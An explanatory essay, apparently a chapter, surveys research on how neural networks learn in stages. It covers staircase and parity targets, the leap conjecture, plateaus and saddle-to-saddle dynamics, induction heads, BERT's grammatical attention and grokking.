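Compare the target x₁x₂x₃ with the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The first is a sparse parity. It equals −1 when an odd number of the three inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise. The second contains the same product plus two simpler terms. These are the eight possible cases:

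| Inputs that are −1 (the rest are +1) | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | 3 |
| only x₃ | −1 | 1 |
| only x₂ | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | +1 | 1 |
| only x₁ | −1 | −3 |
| x₁ and x₃ | +1 | −1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | +1 | 1 |
| all three | −1 | −1 |

In the four cases where x₁ is +1, the parity is +1 twice and −1 twice, so it averages 0. It also averages 0 when x₁ is −1, so knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict the parity. The same is true for x₂ and x₃. Knowing two of the inputs doesn't help either, because the parity still depends on the third.

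The second target averages +1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so the learner can detect the effect of x₁ immediately. It can't detect the effect of x₂ at first, because the target averages 0 whether x₂ is +1 or −1. But when x₁ is +1, the target averages 2 if x₂ is +1 and 0 if x₂ is −1. When x₁ is −1, the two averages are −2 and 0. The effect of x₂ reverses with x₁, so it cancels out until the learner takes x₁ into account.

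The third input takes longer to detect. When x₁ is +1, the target averages 1 whatever x₃ is. When x₂ is also +1, the target is 3 or 1, depending on x₃. The learner therefore needs each input to detect the effect of the next, like climbing a staircase.

### How the slopes change during training

These averages appear in a network's slopes, although the network doesn't calculate them separately. The table is for a unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies a curved function to the total. It shows the main part of the change gradient descent makes to each relevant weight near the start of training, leaving out constant factors.

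| Weight | Push when the target is x₁x₂x₃ | Push when the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂ × w₃ | 1 |
| w₂ | w₁ × w₃ | w₁ |
| w₃ | w₁ × w₂ | w₁ × w₂ |

With 100 inputs, a typical starting weight is about 0.1. For the staircase, w₁ immediately gets a push of 1. As w₁ grows, the push on w₂ grows too, and when w₁ and w₂ are both large, the push on w₃ is strong. For the parity, every push starts at about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which causes the same kind of plateau as a product of several small weights.

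The weak push is also hard to detect, because each example gives only a noisy measurement of it. Averaging over *n* examples reduces the noise to about 1/√*n*, so detecting a push of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. A parity of *k* inputs gives a push of about 1 divided by *d* to the power (*k* − 1)/2, so detecting it takes roughly *d* to the power *k* − 1 examples.

The two targets illustrate how the incremental and threshold views differ. Both end in the same three-input term, but only one rewards the learner for finding the inputs one at a time.

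### The merged-staircase property

Any function of +1 and −1 inputs is a weighted sum of products like these. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) identified which of these sums a network can learn quickly. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new input.

For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ has the property, because each term adds one new input. So does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, because the first four terms each add one new input and the last adds none. But x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because its last term adds two new inputs, x₃ and x₄.

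Abbe and colleagues studied whether two-layer networks that see each example only once can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to *d*, as *d* becomes very large. They proved that under these conditions the networks can learn almost every target with the property, and none without it.

The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ shows why learning stalls without the property. The network learns x₁ quickly. After that, the gradient for each of w₂ and w₃ is proportional to the other weight, as in the two-weight product. The starting weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows, and in the limit that Abbe and colleagues analyzed, both weights start at zero and stay there.

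The word "almost" excludes some symmetrical targets. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves the target unchanged. The network treats x₁ and x₂ identically throughout training, so it can't learn that x₃ is multiplied by x₁ and not by x₂. A target with randomly chosen coefficients has zero probability of having this kind of symmetry.

Some older methods fix their features in advance and learn only how to combine them. They need at least on the order of *d*³ examples to learn either three-input target, or about a million when *d* is 100. The staircase's simpler terms don't help, because these methods can't use one discovery to build the next feature. A network trained by gradient descent can, and it learns the staircase from a number of examples proportional to *d*.

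### The leap, and what it costs with 100 inputs

The merged-staircase property only distinguishes targets that add one input at a time from all others. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) introduced a finer measure called the leap. For any ordering of a target's terms, there is a largest number of new inputs that a single term adds. The leap is the smallest value of that number across all orderings.

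For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the best order adds one new input and then two, so the leap is 2. For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the best order adds two, then two, then none, so the leap is again 2, even though the last term has four inputs.

Abbe and colleagues conjectured that the number of training steps grows as *d* to the power (leap − 1), or in proportion to *d* if the leap is 1. Each step uses one new example and takes computing time proportional to *d*. Total computing time therefore grows as *d* to the power of the leap, with a minimum of *d*². The conjecture leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

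The table applies it to three targets with 100 inputs. All of them include the term x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅.

| Target | New inputs added by each term | Leap | Steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 3, 2 | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 5 | 5 | 100 million | 10 billion |

These numbers let us compare the targets, but they don't predict how long an actual training run takes, which also depends on the missing factors. Removing the first four terms makes training about a million times longer. The gap widens with more inputs. Going from 100 inputs to 200 doubles the number of steps for the first target, quadruples it for the second and multiplies it by 16 for the third. With a leap of 5 and 100 inputs, gradient descent takes about as many steps as there are sets of five inputs to try,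 which is about 75 million.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 units on a target function of 100 inputs, whose four terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of those inputs. Each term included all the inputs of the one before. The network learned the terms in that order. The first took roughly *d* steps, the next two roughly *d*³ each, and the last roughly *d*⁴, as the conjecture predicts for terms that add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs.

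The proof is narrower than the conjecture. It covers only two-layer networks and some targets whose inputs follow a bell curve instead of being +1 or −1. It also assumes that the first layer is trained before the second and that the first layer's weights are kept within fixed limits, neither of which is true of ordinary training. The experiment trained both layers together in the ordinary way, so these training restrictions may be needed more for the proof than for the result.

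They also proved a lower limit, for +1 and −1 inputs, on the resources needed by any method that learns only from averages of the target multiplied by some other function, when those averages contain some error. These resources must grow at least as fast as *d* to the power of the leap. The proof doesn't rely on an unproven assumption about which problems are hard for computers, but the limit doesn't apply to methods that use the examples in other ways.

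### From one plateau to the next

Suppose a network with 100 inputs learns x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the loss is the average squared error. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 2. Training then goes through these stages:

1. For a short time, the loss stays near 2 while the weight on x₁ grows.
2. The network learns the first term, and the loss falls to 1.
3. The loss stays near 1 while the weights on x₂, x₃ and x₄ grow very slowly. The conjecture suggests about 10,000 steps for this leap of 3.
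4. Once these weights are large enough to strengthen one another noticeably, the loss drops quickly to 0.

During each plateau the network is close to a saddle point, so researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A similar sequence can occur in a smaller problem where the target is the sum of two units. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) reports that the network first learns the direction the two units share, which has a leap of 1. It separates them later, because the difference between them has a leap of 2.

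In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain why many kinds of network learn in stages. Their units can be ordinary hidden units, filters in an image network or attention heads in a transformer. Suppose a network with one unit has reached its lowest possible error, and a second unit is added with all its weights at zero. In many designs, the output stays the same and the slope of the error is still zero for every weight. The larger network can therefore stall at the smaller one's best solution, even though using the second unit would reduce the error.

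Something still has to make the new parts grow one at a time. Zhang and colleagues found two ways this can happen.

The first depends on the data. In a simple linear network, the strength of each pattern grows exponentially, and patterns that are more strongly correlated with the answer grow faster. Suppose two patterns both start with a strength of 0.001, and one grows at twice the rate of the other. By the time the network has learned the faster one, at a strength of 1, the slower one has reached only about 0.03.

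The second depends on the starting weights. In some other networks, including a simplified form of attention, a unit's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its size. If the rate equals the square, a unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99. By then, a unit that started at 0.005 has reached only about 0.01, so a twofold lead has become about a hundredfold.

In this second mechanism, the starting weights decide which unit grows first, so chance plays a role, consistent with the lottery-ticket view. The mechanism also explains why more attention heads shortened the plateaus in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, while extra units in the linear network had little effect. With more heads, the largest starting values tend to be closer together, so the next head to grow is less far behind the first. But the winning head still has to develop its function during training.

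Learning in stages doesn't by itself show that earlier skills help with later ones. In the two-pattern example, the slower pattern would have grown just as well without the faster one, whereas in the staircase, learning x₁ makes x₂ visible. Both can produce a series of plateaus and drops, so we can't tell from the loss curve alone whether the network is reusing what it learned.

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics also isn't universal. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't show it, and moderately large weights make the plateaus shorter and less distinct. Networks of tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, probably don't show it in general either. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the training of two-layer networks mathematically, but for deeper networks they have only simulations and a conjecture.

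### Transformers change by adding patterns

A transformer stores its weights in large tables called matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to produce all of its rows. The rank is 1 if every row is a multiple of the first, and 2 if the rows are instead mixtures of two different patterns.

In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) subtracted a transformer's random starting attention weights from its trained ones and looked at the rank of the difference. The rank of the trained weights themselves would reveal little, because a random matrix usually has a high rank to begin with.

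Training a simplified transformer with very small starting weights provably proceeds in stages. In each stage, the loss stays almost level for most of the time and then falls quickly, and the rank of the weights' change from their starting values increases by at most one. The length of each plateau depends on the logarithm of the starting scale, so reducing the starting weights a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only about doubles it.

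The proof doesn't apply directly to the transformers people use, because it assumes that each attention matrix has nonzero weights only along its diagonal, and it excludes the loss that language models normally use. So Boix-Adserà and colleagues also used standard methods to train all the layers of ordinary transformers on three collections of images, and of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The rank of the change again rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. In the image networks, this was clearer when the starting weights were smaller.

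*InRank* (2023) gives related mathematical results for simpler, linear networks whose starting weights are not tiny. These results and the experiments make it less likely that the pattern depends on artificially small starting weights.

These measurements support part of the incremental view, since training adds structure to transformers a little at a time. But they don't show what each new pattern does. A rise in rank could come from a reusable skill or another shallow rule, and we would have to examine the circuits to tell which.

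### Finding the inputs is only half the problem

The leap measures how many inputs the network has to discover at once, but not how hard they are to combine. For example, a target that sums twenty inputs and adds their product has a leap of 1, because the single-input terms reveal every relevant input almost immediately. But the network still has to learn a twenty-input parity, which has over a million possible input combinations.

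The conjecture avoids this problem because it applies only when the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as *d* grows. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that combining many inputs may be hard for an ordinary network even after it has found them. This matters for deep skills because someone may know every fact relevant to a plan and still not know how to put them together.

Extra layers can help if the target provides halfway stages for combining inputs as well as finding them. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, studied what they call hierarchical staircase functions. Each large term in such a function is a combination of a few smaller ones. With eight inputs, one example has three levels:

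- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The full target is a weighted sum of all three. A network can learn the pairs in its first layer, multiply pairs together in the second and multiply the results in the third. Each layer doubles the size of the products, so 1,024 inputs require only ten layers. At each layer the network tests only combinations of terms it has already found, so it never has to search through every possible product.

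Ren and colleagues proved that a deep network can learn such targets efficiently. They also proved that networks with a fixed number of layers can't closely approximate some of these targets when there are many inputs, provided that the units respond smoothly and the weights aren't too large. Better training would not help those networks, because they can't represent the answer.

The learning result uses a special method that trains one layer at a time and adjusts weights individually. It shows that a step-by-step path through many layers exists and that a learning method can follow it, but not that ordinary gradient descent on all the layers together would do so.

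### How networks learn parities without a staircase

A single sparse parity has no simpler terms to help the network. If the target is x₁x₂x₃, a guess of x₁x₂ has zero correlation with it, and so does x₁x₂x₄. A learner that could test only complete guesses would get no indication that it was close.

Networks can still learn small parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested fifteen network configurations on parities of two, three or four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. They varied the loss, the starting weights and the number of examples per update, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tested. Transformers, which they tested separately, needed at least 16 examples per update.

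Most of the networks showed almost no improvement for a long time, then solved the problem quickly. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the idea that the networks changed at random until they happened to find the answer, though the loss alone might suggest it. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, whereas a random search sometimes gets lucky early. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which random examples the network saw. Very wide networks also gained little speed from their extra units, although many parallel random searches should finish sooner than one.

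A small example shows how the slopes can reveal the relevant inputs. It has five inputs, the target x₁x₂, and a unit whose five weights all start at 1. The unit outputs the sum of the inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output is above 0 only when most inputs are +1. Training favors high outputs when the target is +1 and low ones when it is −1.

Over all 32 possible cases, x₁ is uncorrelated with the target. But the unit's slopes depend only on the 16 cases in which it responds. In 11 of these, x₁ multiplied by the target is +1, and in the other 5 it is −1. Averaged over all 32 cases, the difference gives an upward push of 6/32, or 3/16, on the weight of x₁, and the weight of x₂ gets the same push. For each irrelevant input, the counts are 7 and 9, so the push is 1/16 downward. Gradient descent therefore starts to separate the relevant inputs from the others at the first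 update, although this one unit could never compute the parity by itself.

With more relevant inputs, the difference between the pushes gets much smaller but doesn't disappear. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It increased steadily while the loss was almost flat, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on random answers. They also proved that a simplified network learning parities of three or more inputs spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49%, then finishes comparatively quickly.

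As the threshold view says, a half-learned parity is practically useless for getting answers right. But these results show that gradient descent can still make progress at that stage, because it follows slopes too small to noticeably affect the loss.

Even when gradient descent has a path to the solution, that path can be too long to be useful in practice. For a parity of ten inputs out of 100, the conjecture gives about 10¹⁸ steps. Changing the training method doesn't necessarily help. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a version of gradient descent that needs very few updates, but each one requires about *d*^(*k* − 1) examples, where *d* is the total number of inputs and *k* is the number in the parity. Telling the learner one of the relevant bits makes the remaining parity easier, much as a written-out step can.

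Some methods can learn parity easily. If we write the inputs as 0s and 1s, each example gives an equation about which inputs matter, and algebra can solve the equations together. For 100 inputs, a little over 100 examples are usually enough if the answers contain no mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with methods that learn only from approximate averages. One average accurate to 0.01 can test for only about 10,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ parities possible with 100 inputs.

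This explains why it is hard to find an unknown parity among so many, but not every failure. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that standard training also fails on the parity of all the inputs, even with only a moderately large number of them. Every input is relevant in that case, so the difficulty must come partly from how the network learns to combine them.

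### Reusing examples

Most of these results assume that the network is trained on each example only once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows that using the same examples twice can remove some barriers completely.

Suppose the target is x³ − 3x, where x is a hidden combination of many inputs and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of x times the target is 0, so at first the network has no simple correlation to use. But if we cube the target before multiplying it by x, the average is 324, which shows that the target contains information about x that the first update couldn't use.

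The first update leaves traces of those examples in the weights. When the network processes the same examples again, its outputs already depend partly on the correct answers. The second update then works as if the answers had been transformed, which can expose the missing correlation. In a simulation with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, a network began to find the hidden direction for this kind of target after two updates on the same batch. A network that used new examples for each update learned nothing over the same short period.

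Dandi and colleagues proved that, with reuse, the number of examples only has to grow in proportion to *d* for a large class of targets, whatever the leap. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that, for large leaps, the number would still have to grow as *d* to the power of half the leap.

If the target is symmetric, with the same value for x and −x, no transformation of the answers can create a correlation with x. Transforming the answers also can't make a parity correlate with any single input. A parity's only answers are +1 and −1, and any transformation of two values amounts to rescaling and shifting them, so the correlation stays at zero.

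### When correlated inputs supply a step

Parities are hardest to learn when the inputs are independent, which they rarely are in real data. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃, as before, but x₂ and x₃ have the same value 75% of the time. The average of x₂x₃ is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the target averages 0.5 when x₁ is +1 and −0.5 when x₁ is −1. Gradient descent can now detect x₁ from the start, although the rule hasn't changed.

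In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) studied a similar effect in a task where a network has to tell two kinds of input apart. One clue is in the relationships between pairs of input features, and the other appears only in relationships among larger groups, which makes it much harder to find. Each clue depends on a hidden variable that changes from one example to the next.

When the two hidden variables are independent, a single unit needs on the order of *d*³ examples to start finding the harder clue, where *d* is the number of inputs. When they are positively correlated, learning the easy clue also moves the weights towards the harder one, and about *d*(log *d*)² examples are enough. With 128 inputs, that is roughly 3,000 examples instead of 2.1 million, ignoring constant factors. Even a weak correlation can help, and it doesn't have to change which solution is best.

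Larger two-layer networks showed the same effect in simulations with 128 inputs. The correlation cut the time they took to start using the harder clue from more than a million steps to about 10,000, and it removed the long plateaus along the way.

Bardone and Goldt compared these curves with those of a network learning to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10. That network also progressed from simple statistical patterns to more complicated ones without a plateau. This suggests that natural images contain correlations that connect easy patterns to harder ones, though the lack of a plateau could have other causes. If similar connections are common in text, a skill that looks like a large leap when considered alone may be much easier for a language model to learn from its training data.

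## Whether networks learn skills in order, and how suddenly

In the staircase puzzles, learning one input lets a network detect the next, so we know why networks learn the inputs in that order. For skills such as grammar, researchers have to study networks during training. If deep skills grow out of shallow ones, networks should learn easier skills before the harder ones that depend on them, and abilities that seem to appear suddenly should have been developing for some time.

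It is easy to observe that networks learn some skills before others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports, based on copies of language models saved during training, that the models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that combine them. To find out whether the later skills depend on the earlier ones, we have to rule out other reasons for the order. People usually learn to ride a bicycle before they learn to drive, for example, but driving doesn't depend on cycling.

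### Common skills come first

A network may learn one skill before another simply because the training data uses it more often. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate chunks called quanta, such as facts or procedures, which a network either has or lacks. In their theory, the network learns the most frequently useful quanta first. Each new quantum helps with fewer examples than the one before, so the average loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

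They tested the theory on 500 parity puzzles mixed together. Each puzzle used its own three bits out of 100, and extra inputs told the network which puzzle to solve. The most common puzzle made up about 34% of the examples, the tenth about 1.4%, and the hundredth about 0.05%. The loss on each puzzle stayed level for a while and then dropped, usually earlier for more common puzzles. The average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

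Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, wrote equations for a smaller version with five puzzles. In their simplified model, the strength of each skill is the product of two weights, so it grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A puzzle that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long. They adjusted one number to fit a network learning a single puzzle, and the model then predicted fairly well when an ordinary two-layer network would learn each of the five. The paper also reports that a transformer followed the same rule. In that experiment, the fifth puzzle was about 21 times rarer than the first, so by the rule its skill should take about 21 times as long to start appearing.

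Learning one of these puzzles doesn't help with any other, so the order in which the network learns them isn't evidence that it reuses earlier skills. The same is true of the two patterns in the linear network.

### The Domino effect

The delay for rare skills also depends on the training method. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated parity puzzles, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the roughly ten times they expected. The network made little progress on it until it had finished learning the common puzzle, then improved rapidly, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

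They used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales the update for each weight according to how large its recent slopes have been. An extreme version would ignore the size of the slope and move every weight by the same small amount at each update. Suppose that, for one weight, the common puzzle contributes a slope of −1 and the rare puzzle a slope of +0.1. The total is −0.9, so the weight rises by the same amount as it would without the rare puzzle. Once the network has learned the common puzzle, that puzzle's slope is close to 0 and the total is about +0.1, so the weight falls by the same fixed amount per update. The network therefore learns the rare puzzle after the common one but takes no longer to do so, and learning both takes about twice as long as learning the common one alone.

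Liu and colleagues compared the methods in a simplified mathematical model. With the extreme version, the rare skill took at most about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it was. With plain gradient descent, the time grew roughly in proportion to the skill's rarity, as in the equations of Nam and colleagues. Adam was in between.

In the Domino effect, the network starts learning the second skill just as it finishes learning the first. The two puzzles in this experiment had nothing in common except the weights they shared, so this timing is not strong evidence that the second skill needs the first.

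### Competition for space

A network's size can also affect which skills it learns. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) first studied networks that had to compress 32 simple tasks into a limited number of features. They proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the feature helps with it.

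Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%. Each task has a main feature worth 1 point, a second worth 1/4, a third worth 1/9, a fourth worth 1/16, and so on. Multiplying by frequency gives the common task's first four features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's main feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth. A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task, even though it could easily represent the rare one. A task that needs many features is at a similar disadvantage, because each of its features contributes less.

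Small networks learned something whenever they saw the rare task, but updates for the common tasks erased it before the next rare example. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produced weaker updates that left the rare skill intact.

To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. In one, the models compared arbitrary symbols according to a hidden order. In the other, they added the symbols as if they were numbers on a clock. Only the larger models learned the versions that appeared less often in training. The models also learned less from the same number of examples when the researchers inserted 100 every 100 batches instead of one in every batch.

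A small model may lack an ability because it keeps overwriting what it learns, even if the task has useful halfway stages. An ability found only in large models therefore may not be evidence for the threshold view. Huang and colleagues suggest that including more examples of the task could be cheaper than building a larger model. In the language models, though, they varied only how often the tasks appeared, and they tested the effect of complexity only in the simplified setting.

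### Testing for dependence

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which frequency could not explain the order. For every example, a network with 32 input bits had to give the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the four-bit parity just after it mastered both two-bit parities.

To check whether this happened only because four-bit parities are harder, the researchers replaced the third puzzle with the parity of bits 5, 6, 7 and 8, which was the same size and appeared as often but shared no bits with the first two puzzles. The network took much longer to learn the replacement, so learning the first two puzzles must have helped it learn the original third one.

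The network might have combined its two finished answers, as the incremental view predicts for a deep skill. Or it might have learned only which four bits mattered, and separately worked out how to combine them. Either would save time, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. It does show that training can use earlier learning without a designer specifying which skills go together, at least when the parts are as useful as they were here. The network received a separate reward for each two-bit parity, much as the programs in Avida received rewards for simpler functions.

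### Suppressing an early grammatical skill

The best evidence from a language model comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which describes an experiment that removed a possible stepping stone in the training of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Transformers contain attention heads, which control which other words the model draws on when processing each word. During training, some of BERT's heads begin to specialise in grammatical relations. In "the old keys open the door", one head might connect "old" with "keys" and another might connect "open" with "door".

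These connections appeared abruptly, between about 20,000 and 30,000 updates into training, as the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, BERT improved at a grammar test in which it had to prefer a correct sentence, such as "the keys open", to an incorrect one, such as "the keys opens". This order suggests that the attention pattern made the grammatical ability possible. However, when the researchers compared networks trained from different random starts, those with more of the pattern did not reliably perform better.

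Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words in some runs and rewarded it in others. The table gives the results after 100,000 updates, averaged over three random starts. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test. The last column is the average score on other language tasks, after further training on each.

| Grammatical attention | Loss on missing words | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
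|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 updates only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the pattern reduced the network's advantage over guessing on the grammar test by about 30% and eliminated the sharp improvement in grammar. This supports the incremental view, because the pattern fits the definition of an intermediate skill fairly well. It appeared with a large drop in the loss, and later grammatical ability partly depended on it. Encouraging the pattern lowered the loss early in training. In those runs, grammar began to improve before the pattern had fully developed, so a partial version was enough for the improvement to start.

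But even without the pattern, the network did far better than guessing, so it must have found another way to handle much of the grammar. The penalty also stayed in place until the end of training, so it may have done some of the damage by making it harder for the finished network to use related words, rather than by removing a step that later learning depended on.

The runs with temporary suppression help with this second problem, but their results are more complicated. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for only 3,000 updates, it later appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. The network ended up slightly better, although the advantage faded with longer training. When they suppressed the pattern for much longer, the spike in grammatical attention never came back, even after they removed the penalty, but this did only limited harm to the network's overall quality. The network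 did worst when they removed the penalty at around 6,000 updates, while it was still switching to an alternative strategy.

So BERT could use more than one strategy, and the strategies competed. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning a simple pattern too early can keep the network from learning more useful ones. An intermediate skill can therefore help with one later ability and hinder another, so encouraging it as much as possible may be a mistake. In this experiment, extra encouragement did not improve the final grammar score and made the network considerably worse at everything else the researchers measured.

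### The parts of an induction head

Grammatical attention was useful as soon as it appeared. The induction head, a small circuit, is a harder case for the incremental view because its parts seem to be useful only together.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the current word is "Mrs", the head raises the probability of "Dursley". It works with any words, including random sequences that the network has never seen, so in a small way it is a reusable procedure and not a stored phrase. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers:

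1. A previous-token head attaches to each word a record of the word before it. "Dursley" now carries the information "I came after Mrs".
2. When the network reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head looks for a word whose record matches "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" into the prediction.

The induction head needs the records to find the right word, and it is the only part of this circuit that uses them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) write in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that presumably neither head helps reduce the loss on its own. If so, this is the kind of ability that the threshold view describes.

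Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the circuit in 34 transformers as they trained. They also measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses earlier text. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-log unit of the loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was visible as a bump in the overall loss. One-layer models, which are too shallow for the two-step circuit, never showed this change.

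But after the change, models were worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice.

Olsson and colleagues then built the first part of the circuit into the design. They let each attention head match words using a mixture of the current word and the one before it, so the network no longer needed a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, which they had not done before, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. The evidence is strongest for small models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots from all of training for the largest ones.

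### Why the circuit appears suddenly

Singh and colleagues used a small transformer to find out which parts caused the delay. Each example showed two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. The labels were assigned at random for each example, so memorising them was useless. The network soon learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen instead of all five possible labels, which raised its accuracy from 20% to 50%. After a plateau, its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

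The researchers then repeated the training with parts of the circuit fixed in their finished form from the beginning, a method they call clamping. With nothing clamped, the main drop in the loss took about 200,000 updates. With the previous-token part clamped, it took about 75,000. When they clamped everything except the copying step, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly from the start. The matching step also developed much more smoothly when the other parts were clamped.

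They concluded that three components have to develop together: recording the previous word, matching it with the current one, and copying the answer. They compare this to learning three numbers whose product has to reach a target, which causes the same kind of plateau as the products of small weights.

More varied data delayed the circuit in ways that fit this explanation. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the matching step, and adding more labels slowed only the copying step, but either change alone delayed the whole ability.

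The threshold view is therefore right that the separate parts are worth little at the start. But training still reached the complete circuit from random weights, because each part began with a little strength, enough to give the others a weak push. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time the circuit took to appear in a simplified task grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length made it take about four times as long.

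Ordinary text may make an induction head easier to learn than Singh's task did. Knowing the previous word helps predict the next one even without an induction head. After "York", "City" is more likely if the word before was "New" than if it was "of". A previous-token head could develop for that reason and already exist when the rest of the circuit starts to form. But an induction head has only three main components. If planning requires twenty that depend on one another just as much, the same weak push could be far too small to matter.

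### Grokking: a general solution grows out of sight

Sometimes a network answers all its training examples correctly but fails on new ones until much later in training. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what was happening inside a small transformer during the delay.

The task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which is 37 hours past a full turn, so the answer is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

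The finished network represents each number as a rotation around a circle. To add two numbers, it combines their rotations. To score a possible answer, it in effect rotates back by that answer and takes the cosine of the remaining angle, which is 1 if the rotation ends exactly at the starting point and lower otherwise.

One circle is not enough, because if each hour is a small turn, an answer that is off by one gets almost the same score as the right one. The network used five circles, on which one hour is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of about 3.2 degrees each. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, while an answer that is off by one scores about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five circles count equally, the totals are 5 for the correct answer and about −2 for the other.

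Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles mattered, they could measure how much earlier versions of the network relied on them. In one test, they kept only the five circles in the network's output. In another, they removed only those circles and checked how badly the network did on its training examples. If it had just memorised those examples, removing the circles should do little harm.

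These tests revealed three phases:

| Passes through the data | What happened inside | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circuit for rotation grew steadily | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution faded away | Rose to nearly 100% |

So the network had largely learned the general procedure before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers, which had presumably been interfering with the procedure on those pairs.

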